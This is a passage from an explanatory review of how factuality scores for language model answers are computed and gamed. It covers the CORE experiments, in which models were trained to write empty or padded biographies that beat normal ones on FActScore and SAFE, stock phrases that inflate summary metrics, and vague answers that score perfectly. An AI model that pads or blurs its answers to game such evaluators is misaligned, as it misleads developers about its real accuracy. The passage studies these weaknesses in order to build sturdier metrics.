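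The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%. This difference is good evidence that models can partly tell which of their short answers are likely to be correct.

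The check still lowered ordinary accuracy, because all four models gave fewer correct answers with it. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the check, the models were badly overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

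### Older accounts of the tradeoff

Philosophers described the conflict between a claim's safety from error and its content long before language models existed. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, measured a sentence's content by the possibilities it rules out. They imagined a census that records only whether each of three people is male or female, and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. "The first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" rules out 60 of them, while "the first person is male" rules out 32.

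They defined a sentence's content as 1 minus its probability before any evidence is seen. If all 64 results are equally probable, the two sentences have contents of about 0.94 and 0.50. A specific claim is never more probable than a coarser claim it implies, so it always has at least as much content. A sentence adds no content if an earlier one already implies it, so repeated claims would earn no credit under this measure.

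A score that rewarded only content would fail in the opposite way, because a contradiction rules out every possibility and so has the maximum content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe it as "too informative to be true". This measure of content also ignores what a listener wants to know.

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three experiments in which participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. The rankings reflected a tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness. For instance, if the distance between two cities is 480 miles, someone might prefer "450 to 470 miles" to "100 to 2,000 miles", even though only the wider range is right. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that a fair assessment of an estimate should consider the people who use it, as well as how often such estimates are right.

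People make the same tradeoff when they answer questions. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) proposed that people want an answer to be both likely enough to be true and specific enough to be worth giving. Sometimes no answer meets both standards. Suppose someone with the probabilities in the Tarrow table wants to be 95% sure and to name at least the decade. "The 1890s" is too uncertain and "the 19th century" is too vague. Participants in the study could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but they often gave answers that fell short of their own standard of confidence, particularly when they knew little. The results also suggest that people may prefer to say "don't know", when they have that option, because it avoids the conflict.

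## Testing a factuality score with empty answers

The arithmetic shows how a precision score could be higher for an answer that tells the reader less. Real scorers also have rules about relevance, repetition and length, which might prevent this. The most direct test is to give the scorer *empty answers*, made of obvious, general or repeated truths that tell the reader almost nothing, and see whether they score higher than ordinary answers.

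When researchers test factuality metrics with altered text, they usually add mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples, including GO FIGURE, a 2021 study that put increasing numbers of errors into correct summaries to see whether scores fell. Scores based on word overlap sometimes rose. A test with empty answers instead takes out the information and leaves only true statements.

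### Models trained to write empty biographies

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, ran this test on FActScore and SAFE. (A conference version, *Core*, followed in July 2025.) They chose 1,024 people who each have a single Wikipedia page. They sampled evenly from 16 groups, one for each combination of four levels of fame and four sets of continents, so that well-known Americans and Europeans would not make up most of the list. They set aside 112 of the people for testing.

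Next, they wrote two empty biographies for each of five people. One was uninformative, with sentences such as "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The other was repetitive; the one for the footballer Adil Rami repeats in twenty different ways that he plays football. They then had Mistral-7B, a small open model, use these examples to write similar texts about the people in the larger set.

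The researchers then used the results to fine-tune Mistral-7B itself and GPT-2, a much weaker model that OpenAI released in 2019. Afterward, both models wrote empty biographies when given FActScore's ordinary prompt.

FActScore gave Mistral's normal biographies 54.0%, its uninformative ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, about 28 percentage points above the normal ones from Mistral, a newer model, even though they contained almost no information. The study has no score for GPT-2's normal biographies, so it can't show how much GPT-2 gained.

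GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs some knowledge about a person before it can repeat it. A model needs no such knowledge to write "Tarrow exists", but if it wrongly states twenty times that Tarrow was a chemist, it makes twenty errors. *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical answers, also warns that repeated claims can artificially raise or lower a score.

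The researchers repeated the test with SAFE, with a version of FActScore that splits sentences more finely, and on questions about culture, geography and medicine. Empty answers beat Mistral's normal answers in 17 of 24 comparisons, and GPT-2 wrote the empty answers in all seven exceptions. The gain was smaller where normal answers already scored well. In medicine, for example, Mistral's empty answers scored 83.6% and its normal ones 83.4%.

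Mistral-7B also did the splitting and checking in these tests. On FActScore's original data, Mistral's scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.95 with GPT-3.5's, so the results probably aren't peculiar to Mistral. A stronger checker might still treat some empty claims differently.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained the models to give empty answers, so the results show that someone can inflate the score, but not that deployed models do. A developer would also notice immediately if a chatbot replied that Toyoko Tokiwa has weight, but could more easily miss padding in an otherwise normal answer.

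### Using padding to hide errors

A second experiment tested this kind of padding. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and extracted the claims that FActScore had marked as supported. Each claim then had a 50% chance of being made false by GPT-3.5. GPT-4o combined the resulting claims into a readable biography, and the researchers added empty sentences from the models trained to write them.

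With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. More padding widened the gap.

The same thing happens with answer A. Suppose someone keeps only its seven correct claims, then makes three of them false, for example by changing Tarrow's home town from Dundee to Aberdeen. Precision is now 4/7, or about 57%. Adding three obvious truths brings it to 7/10, answer A's original 70%. Adding a fourth raises it to 8/11, or about 73%.

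Before padding, the corrupted biographies may have scored only slightly below Mistral's normal ones. The procedure left out claims that were already unsupported and made about half of the others false, so precision should have started at around 50%, compared with 54.0% for the normal biographies. Even so, the padding corrected none of the planted errors, and a reader who trusted the higher score would have chosen the worse biography.

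### How the Core filter works

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, is a filter that runs after a scorer splits an answer into claims and before it checks them. It relies on *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Tarrow was born in 1897" entails "Tarrow was born in the 19th century". An *entailment model* is a language model trained to judge whether one text entails another.

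The filter has five steps:

1. It checks each claim against the sentence it came from. If the sentence doesn't entail the claim, the splitter has probably made a mistake, as FActScore's did with one claim about Michael Collins.
2. It compares the claims in pairs. If either claim in a pair entails the other, the filter can keep only one of them.
3. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising the claim would be to someone who knew only some obvious facts.
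4. It selects the set of claims with the highest total weight. The set must contain no pair ruled out in step 2, and at least a chosen share of its claims must have passed step 1.
5. It sends only the selected claims to the checker. The score is the share of these that are supported.

The obvious facts in step 3 come from a list. For biographies the list has nine entries: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is known to somebody and is a star. For a claim $c_i$ and a list of obvious facts $H$, the weight is

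$$w_i=\min_{h\in H}\,-\log P(c_i\mid h)$$

A second model estimates $P(c_i\mid h)$, the probability of the claim given one of the obvious facts. The minimum comes from whichever obvious fact makes the claim most probable. Suppose that, given only that Tarrow is a person, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to her having had a mother, 0.25 to her having been born in the 19th century, and 0.01 to her having been born in 1897. With natural logarithms, the weights are about 0.01, 1.4 and 4.6. Like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of content, this weighting favors claims that rule out more possibilities.

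A low positive weight doesn't remove a claim, because the claim still adds to the total. Core therefore uses an ordinary entailment model to find claims that follow from the list and gives them a weight just below zero. Including one would lower the total, so the filter leaves it out.

Step 4 is an *integer programming* problem, which means finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of rules. If $x_i$ is 1 when the filter keeps claim $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

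$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j$$

together with the rule about the share of claims that passed step 1.

The weights determine which version of a repeated fact the filter keeps. Jiang and colleagues give four claims about Collins as an example, ranging from "Michael Collins was a pilot" to the full statement that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The filter could keep any one of the four if they all had the same weight, but it keeps the full statement when the weights are based on surprise.

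The weights can also penalize a model that lists every possible answer. Suppose a splitter turns "The coin lands heads and tails" into the whole statement and its two halves. Keeping the two halves would give a score of 50%, because exactly one of them is right. But the whole statement has the highest weight because it is impossible, so Core keeps it instead and the score is zero.

### How well the filter works

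The table shows each score before and after filtering, in percent.

| Scorer and subject | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
| FActScore with finer splitting, biographies | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.16 | 40.5 → 7.32 |
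| SAFE, biographies | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
| FActScore, culture and entertainment | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| FActScore, geography | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
| SAFE, medicine | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

With the filter, normal answers scored higher than empty ones in all 24 comparisons. In the padding experiment, the filtered scores of the corrupted biographies stayed fairly stable and never rose above those of the originals.

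The margin is sometimes small. With finer splitting, Mistral's uninformative biographies still scored 43.6%, less than five points below its normal ones. The filter also lowered the score of normal medical answers by 12 points, compared with less than six for any other subject. Core may have removed either padding or correct claims that a patient would want, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

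### Applying the filter to answers A, B and C

The table gives probable scores for the three answers about Agnes Tarrow, based on entailment judgments made by hand instead of by running the software. The last column adds an optional relevance check, which gives zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences.

| Answer | No filter | Core | Core with relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: specific, with three errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
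| B: vague on every point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C: answer A plus ten obvious truths | 85% | 80% | 70% |

Answer A keeps all ten claims, because none of them entails another or follows from the list of obvious facts.

Five of the obvious truths in answer C are about Tarrow herself, such as "Tarrow was a human being" and "Tarrow had a mother". They follow, more or less, from the fact that she is a person, so Core should drop them. The other five, such as "Mosses are plants" and "Iceland is an island", don't follow from anything on the list. If Core keeps all five, C has 12 supported claims out of 15, or 80%. A relevance check that removed them would bring C back down to 70%, the same score as A.

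Answer B is a harder case. "Tarrow came from Scotland" and "Tarrow spent some time teaching" aren't true of everyone, so the filter keeps them. An entailment model might drop one or two of the others as repetitions, but B would still score 100% because every claim in it is supported.

Core therefore protects against padding much better than against vagueness. The weights affect which claims it selects, but each selected claim then counts equally. Even a score that used the weights in the final average would give B full marks, because none of B's claims is wrong. To rank A above B, a score has to give credit for how much an answer says.

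Removing duplicates can even increase the advantage of vague answers. In the earlier example of a model unsure of Tarrow's date of birth, splitting the exact date into four claims gave an expected precision of about 72%. Core would keep only the exact date, so expected precision would fall to 40%. Naming only the century would still give an expected precision of 99%.

### Where the filter could fail

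Core depends on its entailment models. Jiang and colleagues tried three, and the resulting scores for individual answers correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. But they ran this comparison on Mistral's normal biographies. Empty answers contain many more repeated and obvious claims, so errors in judging entailment could affect their scores more.

The list of obvious facts may be a bigger weakness. Someone has to write a list for each subject or have a language model produce one. The biography list also includes claims that aren't true of everyone, such as "is famous" and "is a star". If a model falsely described an obscure schoolteacher as famous, Core would probably remove the claim before anyone checked it.

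The list also closely resembles the answers used to test it. It includes all four ideas in the hand-written examples: that people exist, breathe, have certain abilities and are known to somebody. The test therefore shows that Core can remove the kind of empty claim its designers had in mind. It is weaker evidence that Core can remove other kinds, such as "Tarrow had a higher education". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee protection against every way of inflating the score.

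### Meaningless phrases that raise the scores of summaries

Scores for summaries have a similar problem. These measure whether a summary agrees with its source document, and many give a single number without splitting the summary into claims. Ramprasad and Wallace tested six of them in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024). Five use models built or trained for comparing texts: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The sixth is a rating of the summary by GPT-4o-mini.

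To find phrases that might raise the scores, the researchers looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. From these they chose the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document, and varied the wording slightly for each metric.

They first used each phrase in place of the summary. This raised the average scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the phrases contained no information about the source. Adding a phrase to the end of the original summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting factual errors did. In one example, which the researchers say they picked for its effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

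The increases were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and small ones, such as Llama-7B. A leaderboard based on one of these metrics could therefore rank a weaker model first because of a stock phrase.

Another test was closer to answer C. The researchers took summaries containing errors and added random sentences from the source. The added sentences agreed with the source but left the errors in place. Scores on most of the metrics still improved, in many cases at least as much as after a correction.

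Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge the objection that the metrics were never meant to score such strange text, but point out that people generally present them as suitable for any document and summary. The objection is stronger for the bare phrases than for the added source sentences, since a real summary could easily include an irrelevant but accurate sentence.

Adding the phrases barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. But the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contained false information, it rated a true but unsupported summary higher than a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

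A judge that resists padding may still be poor at measuring errors. Gharsallah and colleagues added increasing numbers of mistakes to correct answers and tested whether scores fell accordingly. A claim-by-claim metric from RAGAS, a set of tools for evaluating systems that look up information, ordered the answers more accurately than language models asked to judge each answer as a whole.

### Newer scorers and newer tests

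Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested FActScore with GPT-4o as both splitter and checker, so their results don't depend on a small model like Mistral. They took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answers either left out that he was Apache or called him Sioux.

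Answers missing the key fact got about the same FActScore as the originals. Some of these shortened answers had lost much more than one fact. On open-ended questions, the average number of claims fell from 29 to 20, but the score barely changed. Answers with a false key fact scored only about 5% to 7% lower than the originals.

VeriScore also gives credit for padding. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to score answers from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from versions they trained to be more factual. They didn't ask any of these models to write empty answers.

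The answers still contained many empty claims. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate, and VeriScore counted these claims as supported. In another biography, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims.

For all but one model, which gave extremely short answers, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. When the researchers used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions. The original Llama model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 28.3%, so even a model without the extra training had been getting some credit for irrelevant claims.

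These drops are probably overstated. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the relevance filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, so the filter was removing many claims that belonged in the answer. The results also come from small open models, so they don't show how common such padding is in the largest chatbots.

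Splitters can also add padding, as SAFE's did. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) compares several ways of extracting claims and reports that one added many obvious and overlapping claims.

### Setting up a test

A developer can run a small version of these tests before relying on a metric. The test needs a set of typical questions, a normal answer to each, and some altered answers that are clearly worse.

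| Altered answer | How to make it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious truths | Write only things that would be true of any person, place or drug | It scores above the normal answer |
| Repetition | Reword one correct claim twenty times | It scores above the normal answer |
| Padded errors | Make half the correct claims false, then add obvious truths | The score recovers |
| Coarse claims | Replace years with centuries, towns with countries and numbers with "several" | It scores above the normal answer |
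| Missing key fact | Delete the part that answers the question | The score hardly changes |
| Stock phrase | Add "the document discusses" to a summary | The score rises |

The test with coarse claims is especially important because Core's experiments didn't include vague versions of specific answers, and answer B suggests that the filter would fail the test.

The altered answers should go through the full scoring process, including any rule that rejects unsuitable answers. According to *Thomson* (2026), the FACTS Grounding benchmark first disqualifies answers that don't address the user's request, so that models can't raise their scores with minimal answers. A test that skipped this step would make the benchmark look easier to game than it is.

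How a score treats answers with no claims can matter even more. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained usually replied with a word or two, and VeriScore often extracted no claims from these replies. On one set of questions, the model's precision was 10.1% if answers with no claims counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out of the average. A developer should therefore choose a rule for them before comparing scores.

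Small differences in score may also be noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Scoring each normal answer several times shows how much its score varies by chance. If an altered answer scores higher by less than that amount, the difference may be due to chance.

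## Scoring how much an answer says as well as how accurate it is

Core removes padding but still gives answer B a perfect score, so a scorer also has to measure how much each answer says. Researchers did this with human ratings before FActScore appeared.

### Rating specificity and informativeness by hand

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) describe Meena, Google's chatbot for open-ended conversation. They worried that a chatbot could score well with vague replies if people judged only whether its replies made sense. To show this, they made GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot.

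The workers then judged whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis," a reply about Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" isn't, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two ratings gave DialoGPT 51% and GenericBot 35%.

Specificity was harder to judge than sense. Workers agreed with each other 66% of the time on specificity and 76% on sense. People aren't always specific either. Their replies were sensible 97% of the time and averaged 86% across the two ratings, which implies that about 75% were specific.

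These ratings suit one-line replies better than biographies. Workers had to mark a reply as not making sense if it contained any factual error, and a reply marked that way couldn't count as specific. A worker who noticed one error in answer A would therefore give it zero on both ratings, while B would probably get at least half marks.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) faced a similar problem in *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They count an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" every time. They therefore also rate whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror," which is true but uninformative.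 The largest version falsely predicted seven years of bad luck.

The best model tested on TruthfulQA was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often the largest GPT-3 model was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. A developer who looked only at truthfulness could have mistaken an increase in noncommittal answers for better knowledge.

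*Listen to the Layers* (2026) still uses both ratings. It multiplies them and describes the result as the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative, but this is correct only if the two ratings are independent. Lin and colleagues' best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions and informative answers to 63% (21% true and 42% false). Multiplying 58% by 63% gives 37%, well above the 21% that were both truthful and informative. Counting the answers that pass both ratings is safer.

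TruthfulQA can count an answer as informative if it is merely relevant to the question. Answer B would be rated both truthful and informative, while answer A would fail the truthfulness rating because of its errors. The ratings can identify answers that say nothing, but they can't show that B says less than A.

### Penalising answers with too few claims

Claim-based scores can measure quantity without human raters. FActScore's software multiplies precision by a penalty when an answer has fewer than $\gamma$ claims. For an answer $y$ with $|A_y|$ claims and precision $f(y)$, the penalised score is

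$$f(y)\times\min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-\gamma/|A_y|}\right)$$

By default, $\gamma$ is 10, according to the copy of the software's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. With that value, an answer with five claims keeps about 37% of its precision, and an answer with one claim keeps almost nothing. The penalty has no effect on the Tarrow answers, because A and B have ten claims each and C has twenty. The penalty also counts false claims, so a model can avoid it by adding them.

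F1@K counts only supported claims. Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which also introduced SAFE and a set of questions called LongFact. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains their reasoning. It is usually impossible to list everything an ideal long answer should include, so they chose a number, $K$, of supported claims that a user would want. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

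$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision and $R_K$ is the recall score. The last formula is their *harmonic mean*, an average that stays low if either number is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

The table shows the results for the three Tarrow answers. The last column leaves out the cap that stops recall from going above 1.

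| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 | F1@10 without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: specific, with three errors | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| B: vague on every point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C: answer A plus ten obvious truths | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.13 |

A comes last in every column. The vague answer scores highest with a target of ten, and the padded one scores highest with a target of twenty. SAFE's relevance check might remove the five claims in C that aren't about Tarrow, such as "Mosses are plants". C's F1@10 would then be 0.89, still higher than A's.

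Without the cap, C's recall at $K=10$ is 17/10, or 1.7, so its combined score is above 1. Uncapped F1@K simplifies to $2S/(S+N+K)$, so the score of an answer made entirely of supported claims approaches 2 as the answer gets longer. Song and colleagues cap recall at 1 in VeriScore, and any other implementation needs the same cap.

### Why one target doesn't suit every answer

F1@K does correct one fault of plain precision, which penalises a model for including a useful claim that it is less sure of. While an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, adding a claim with probability $q$ of being supported raises the expected score if

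$$q>\frac{S}{S+N+K}$$

The right-hand side is half the current score. For answer A with a target of 20, that half is 7/30, or about 23%. In the earlier example, the claim that Tarrow had discovered a new species of moss had a 65% chance of being true. That was too low to raise A's precision, but it is high enough to raise A's F1@20.

A claim with a 30% chance of being right would also raise the score, though few readers would want it stated as fact. Once the answer reaches the target, recall can't rise and the score depends only on precision, so there is again an incentive to pad the answer with safe claims. Even below the target, coarse claims are the safest way to earn credit.

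The choice of target can also change which answer scores higher. Min and colleagues found that biographies written by people contained 29 claims on average and GPT-4's contained 61. With a target of 60 claims, a human biography with 29 correct claims and no errors would score 0.65, while a machine-written one with 46 correct claims and 15 errors would score 0.76. With a target of 26, which VeriScore used for biographies, the human biography would score 1 and the machine-written one 0.86.

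*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes $K$ as the number of supported facts a user wants, but that number depends on the question. Someone who asks only when Tarrow was born wants one fact. If $K$ is 20, the correct reply "1897" scores less than 0.1.

Song and colleagues set a separate target for each type of question, using the median number of claims in the answers they were comparing. This is more flexible, but it makes one model's score depend on the other models' answers. If only answers A, B and C are compared, the median is 10 and A scores 0.70. Adding two more twenty-claim answers raises the median to 20, and A's score falls to 0.47 although A hasn't changed. Scores from studies with different targets are therefore hard to compare.

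Choosing $K$ is much easier when a task supplies the facts. *Precise Information Control* tests whether a model can write a text that includes every claim on a list, so it sets $K$ to the number of claims on the list.

### Comparing an answer with a list of expected facts

A scorer can also define recall as the share of expected facts that an answer covers. *Beyond Precision* lists the expected facts using documents it retrieves for each question. Suppose the list for Tarrow gives the correct, specific version of each of the ten points in answer A. A and C cover the same seven, so each has a recall of 70%. B covers none, because "born in the 19th century" doesn't tell a reader that she was born in 1897.

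Combining this recall with precision gives A 0.70, B 0 and C 0.77. B now scores below A. C stays ahead because padding still raises its precision, but Core with its relevance check would bring C down to A's level. However, the list gives B no credit for true statements such as "Tarrow came from Scotland", which seems too harsh.

Matching claims with the list can also be difficult. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that several claims may together cover one fact. For example, "Tarrow was born in 1897" and "She published her guide in the year she turned 37" establish that the guide came out in 1934. Twenty claims can be combined in more than a million ways, so a program can't check every combination.

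People can write the lists instead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's set of factuality tests. For one of them, FACTS Multimodal, annotators listed the facts essential to answering each question about an image. A judge model gives credit only to answers that cover these essential facts and don't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

Requiring answers to cover the essential facts changed the ranking. GPT-5 mini had the most answers without contradictions, 65.1%, but it covered the essential facts in only 58.8% and came fifth overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first because it covered them in 67.7%, even though only 58.8% of its answers were free of contradictions. The judge's coverage ratings correlated at 0.64 with those of human raters, so small differences between models may not mean much.

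### Giving partial credit for coarse answers

In many tests, a coarse answer gets either full marks or none. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a method called GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels") that gives coarse answers partial credit. Each question has a list of correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For example, the list for where the actress Fiona Lewis was born is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England.

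The scorer looks for the first entry that matches the model's answer. Accuracy is 1 if any entry matches and 0 if none does. If the match is entry number $i$, then

$$\text{informativeness}=e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

The first entry always scores 1, and the number $\lambda$ determines how quickly the score falls for coarser entries. A wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero for informativeness, but the accuracy score excludes questions the model declines to answer.

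The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the model was unsure when Tarrow was born. Each expected score is the probability that the answer is true multiplied by the answer's informativeness.

| Answer | Probability that it is true | Expected score, λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1897 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| 1897 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
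| The 1890s | 0.90 | 0.81 | **0.60** | 0.33 |
| The 19th century | 0.99 | **0.85** | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Moving one step down the list is worthwhile if it multiplies the probability of being right by more than $e^{\lambda}$, which is about 1.22 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. Moving from the year to the decade multiplies the probability by 1.5, but moving from the decade to the century multiplies it by only 1.1, so the model should name the decade. Setting $\lambda$ too low makes vagueness the best strategy, and setting it too high encourages guessing.

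The formula counts steps on the list rather than the information lost at each one. Moving from the exact day to the year allows 365 times as many possible days, and moving from the decade to the century allows ten times as many, but both reduce the score by the same proportion. Adding "May 1897" to the list would lower the score for "1897" without making that answer any less useful.

Yona and colleagues built their lists from EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and works. They gave a language model each question, its original answer and short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database, and had it write coarser answers. The resulting lists cover 12,452 questions and average 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 358 answers, all were factually correct, but 6% were uninformative, such as "a music label" when the question was which music label represents a singer, and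 9% were in the wrong order.

### Making answers as specific as the model's knowledge

Yona and colleagues also developed *Decoding with Response Aggregation* (DRAG), a method for producing coarser answers when a model is unsure. It randomly samples several answers from the model to the same question. A language model then writes what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing useful. For example, when the researchers asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, its answers included three different dates in 1958. All three were wrong, but the year was right, so DRAG should answer "1958".

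They tested it on two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. With ordinary decoding, accepting coarse answers raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, even when those answers were wrong. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points.

DRAG reduced the smaller model's errors from 50% of questions to between 35% and 37%. Prompting the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. With DRAG, it gave correct but coarse answers to about 20% of the questions.

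DRAG also made exact answers less common. Judging by the published shares, the smaller model gave the most specific correct answer to about 45% of questions with ordinary decoding and about 37% with DRAG. Yona and colleagues report that average informativeness rose, but with these rounded figures, that is true only if a coarse answer gets at least about half the credit of an exact one.

DRAG's accuracy also fell much less for obscure subjects when coarse answers counted as correct. This could mean models know something general about people whose details they can't recall. But Yona and colleagues point out that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian, without knowing anything about them.

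The lists are still worth the effort because an ordinary similarity score can't replace them. Yona and colleagues scored the larger model's answers with BLEURT, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. Coarse but correct answers scored 0.28 on average, barely higher than wrong answers at 0.26.

The method covers short answers, but a scorer could treat the ten points about Tarrow as ten questions. Answer A would then average 0.70. Answer C would also average 0.70, because its obvious truths don't answer any of the questions, so padding would no longer help. If each of B's claims matched the third entry on its list, B would average 0.67 with a $\lambda$ of 0.2 and 0.37 with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, both below A. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, B would average 0.82 and rank above A.

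### Why weighting claims is not enough

It may seem simpler to keep factual precision and give specific claims more weight. If claim $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the claim is supported and 0 when it isn't, weighted precision is

$$P_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

As with Core's weights, B still scores 100%, because the top and bottom of the fraction are equal.

Weights still help with other problems. Wanner and colleagues found that when an answer gets its key information wrong, precision is low after the first few claims and rises as the answer gets longer. Giving important claims more weight should make such errors harder to hide. They also tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but left this version out of their main score because it assumes each claim is strictly more important than the next.

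To lower B's score, a scorer has to compare the total weight of the supported claims with a target that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose each specific claim in A has a weight of 4.6, each vague claim in B has 1.4 and each obvious truth in C has 0.01. These are the weights that the earlier Core example gave to a birth year, a birth century and having had a mother. The target can then be 46, the total weight of ten specific claims.

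| Answer | Weighted precision | Supported weight as a share of the target | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| B | 100% | 30% | 0.47 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

A now beats B because the target is fixed, and C gains almost nothing from its padding because the claims are weighted. If every claim had the same weight, this score would be F1@10. The target still has to suit the question, as $K$ does.

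An answer can similarly be compared with a more specific version of itself. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calculates how much of an answer's information remains after a model makes it vaguer.

### Disqualifying answers that don't address the request

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model's answer stays within the contents of a document. It uses an *eligibility check* to disqualify unresponsive answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the document but gives no reasons.

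In the first version, three judge models checked whether each answer addressed the request, and an answer was ineligible only if all three found that it did not. Ineligible answers counted as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

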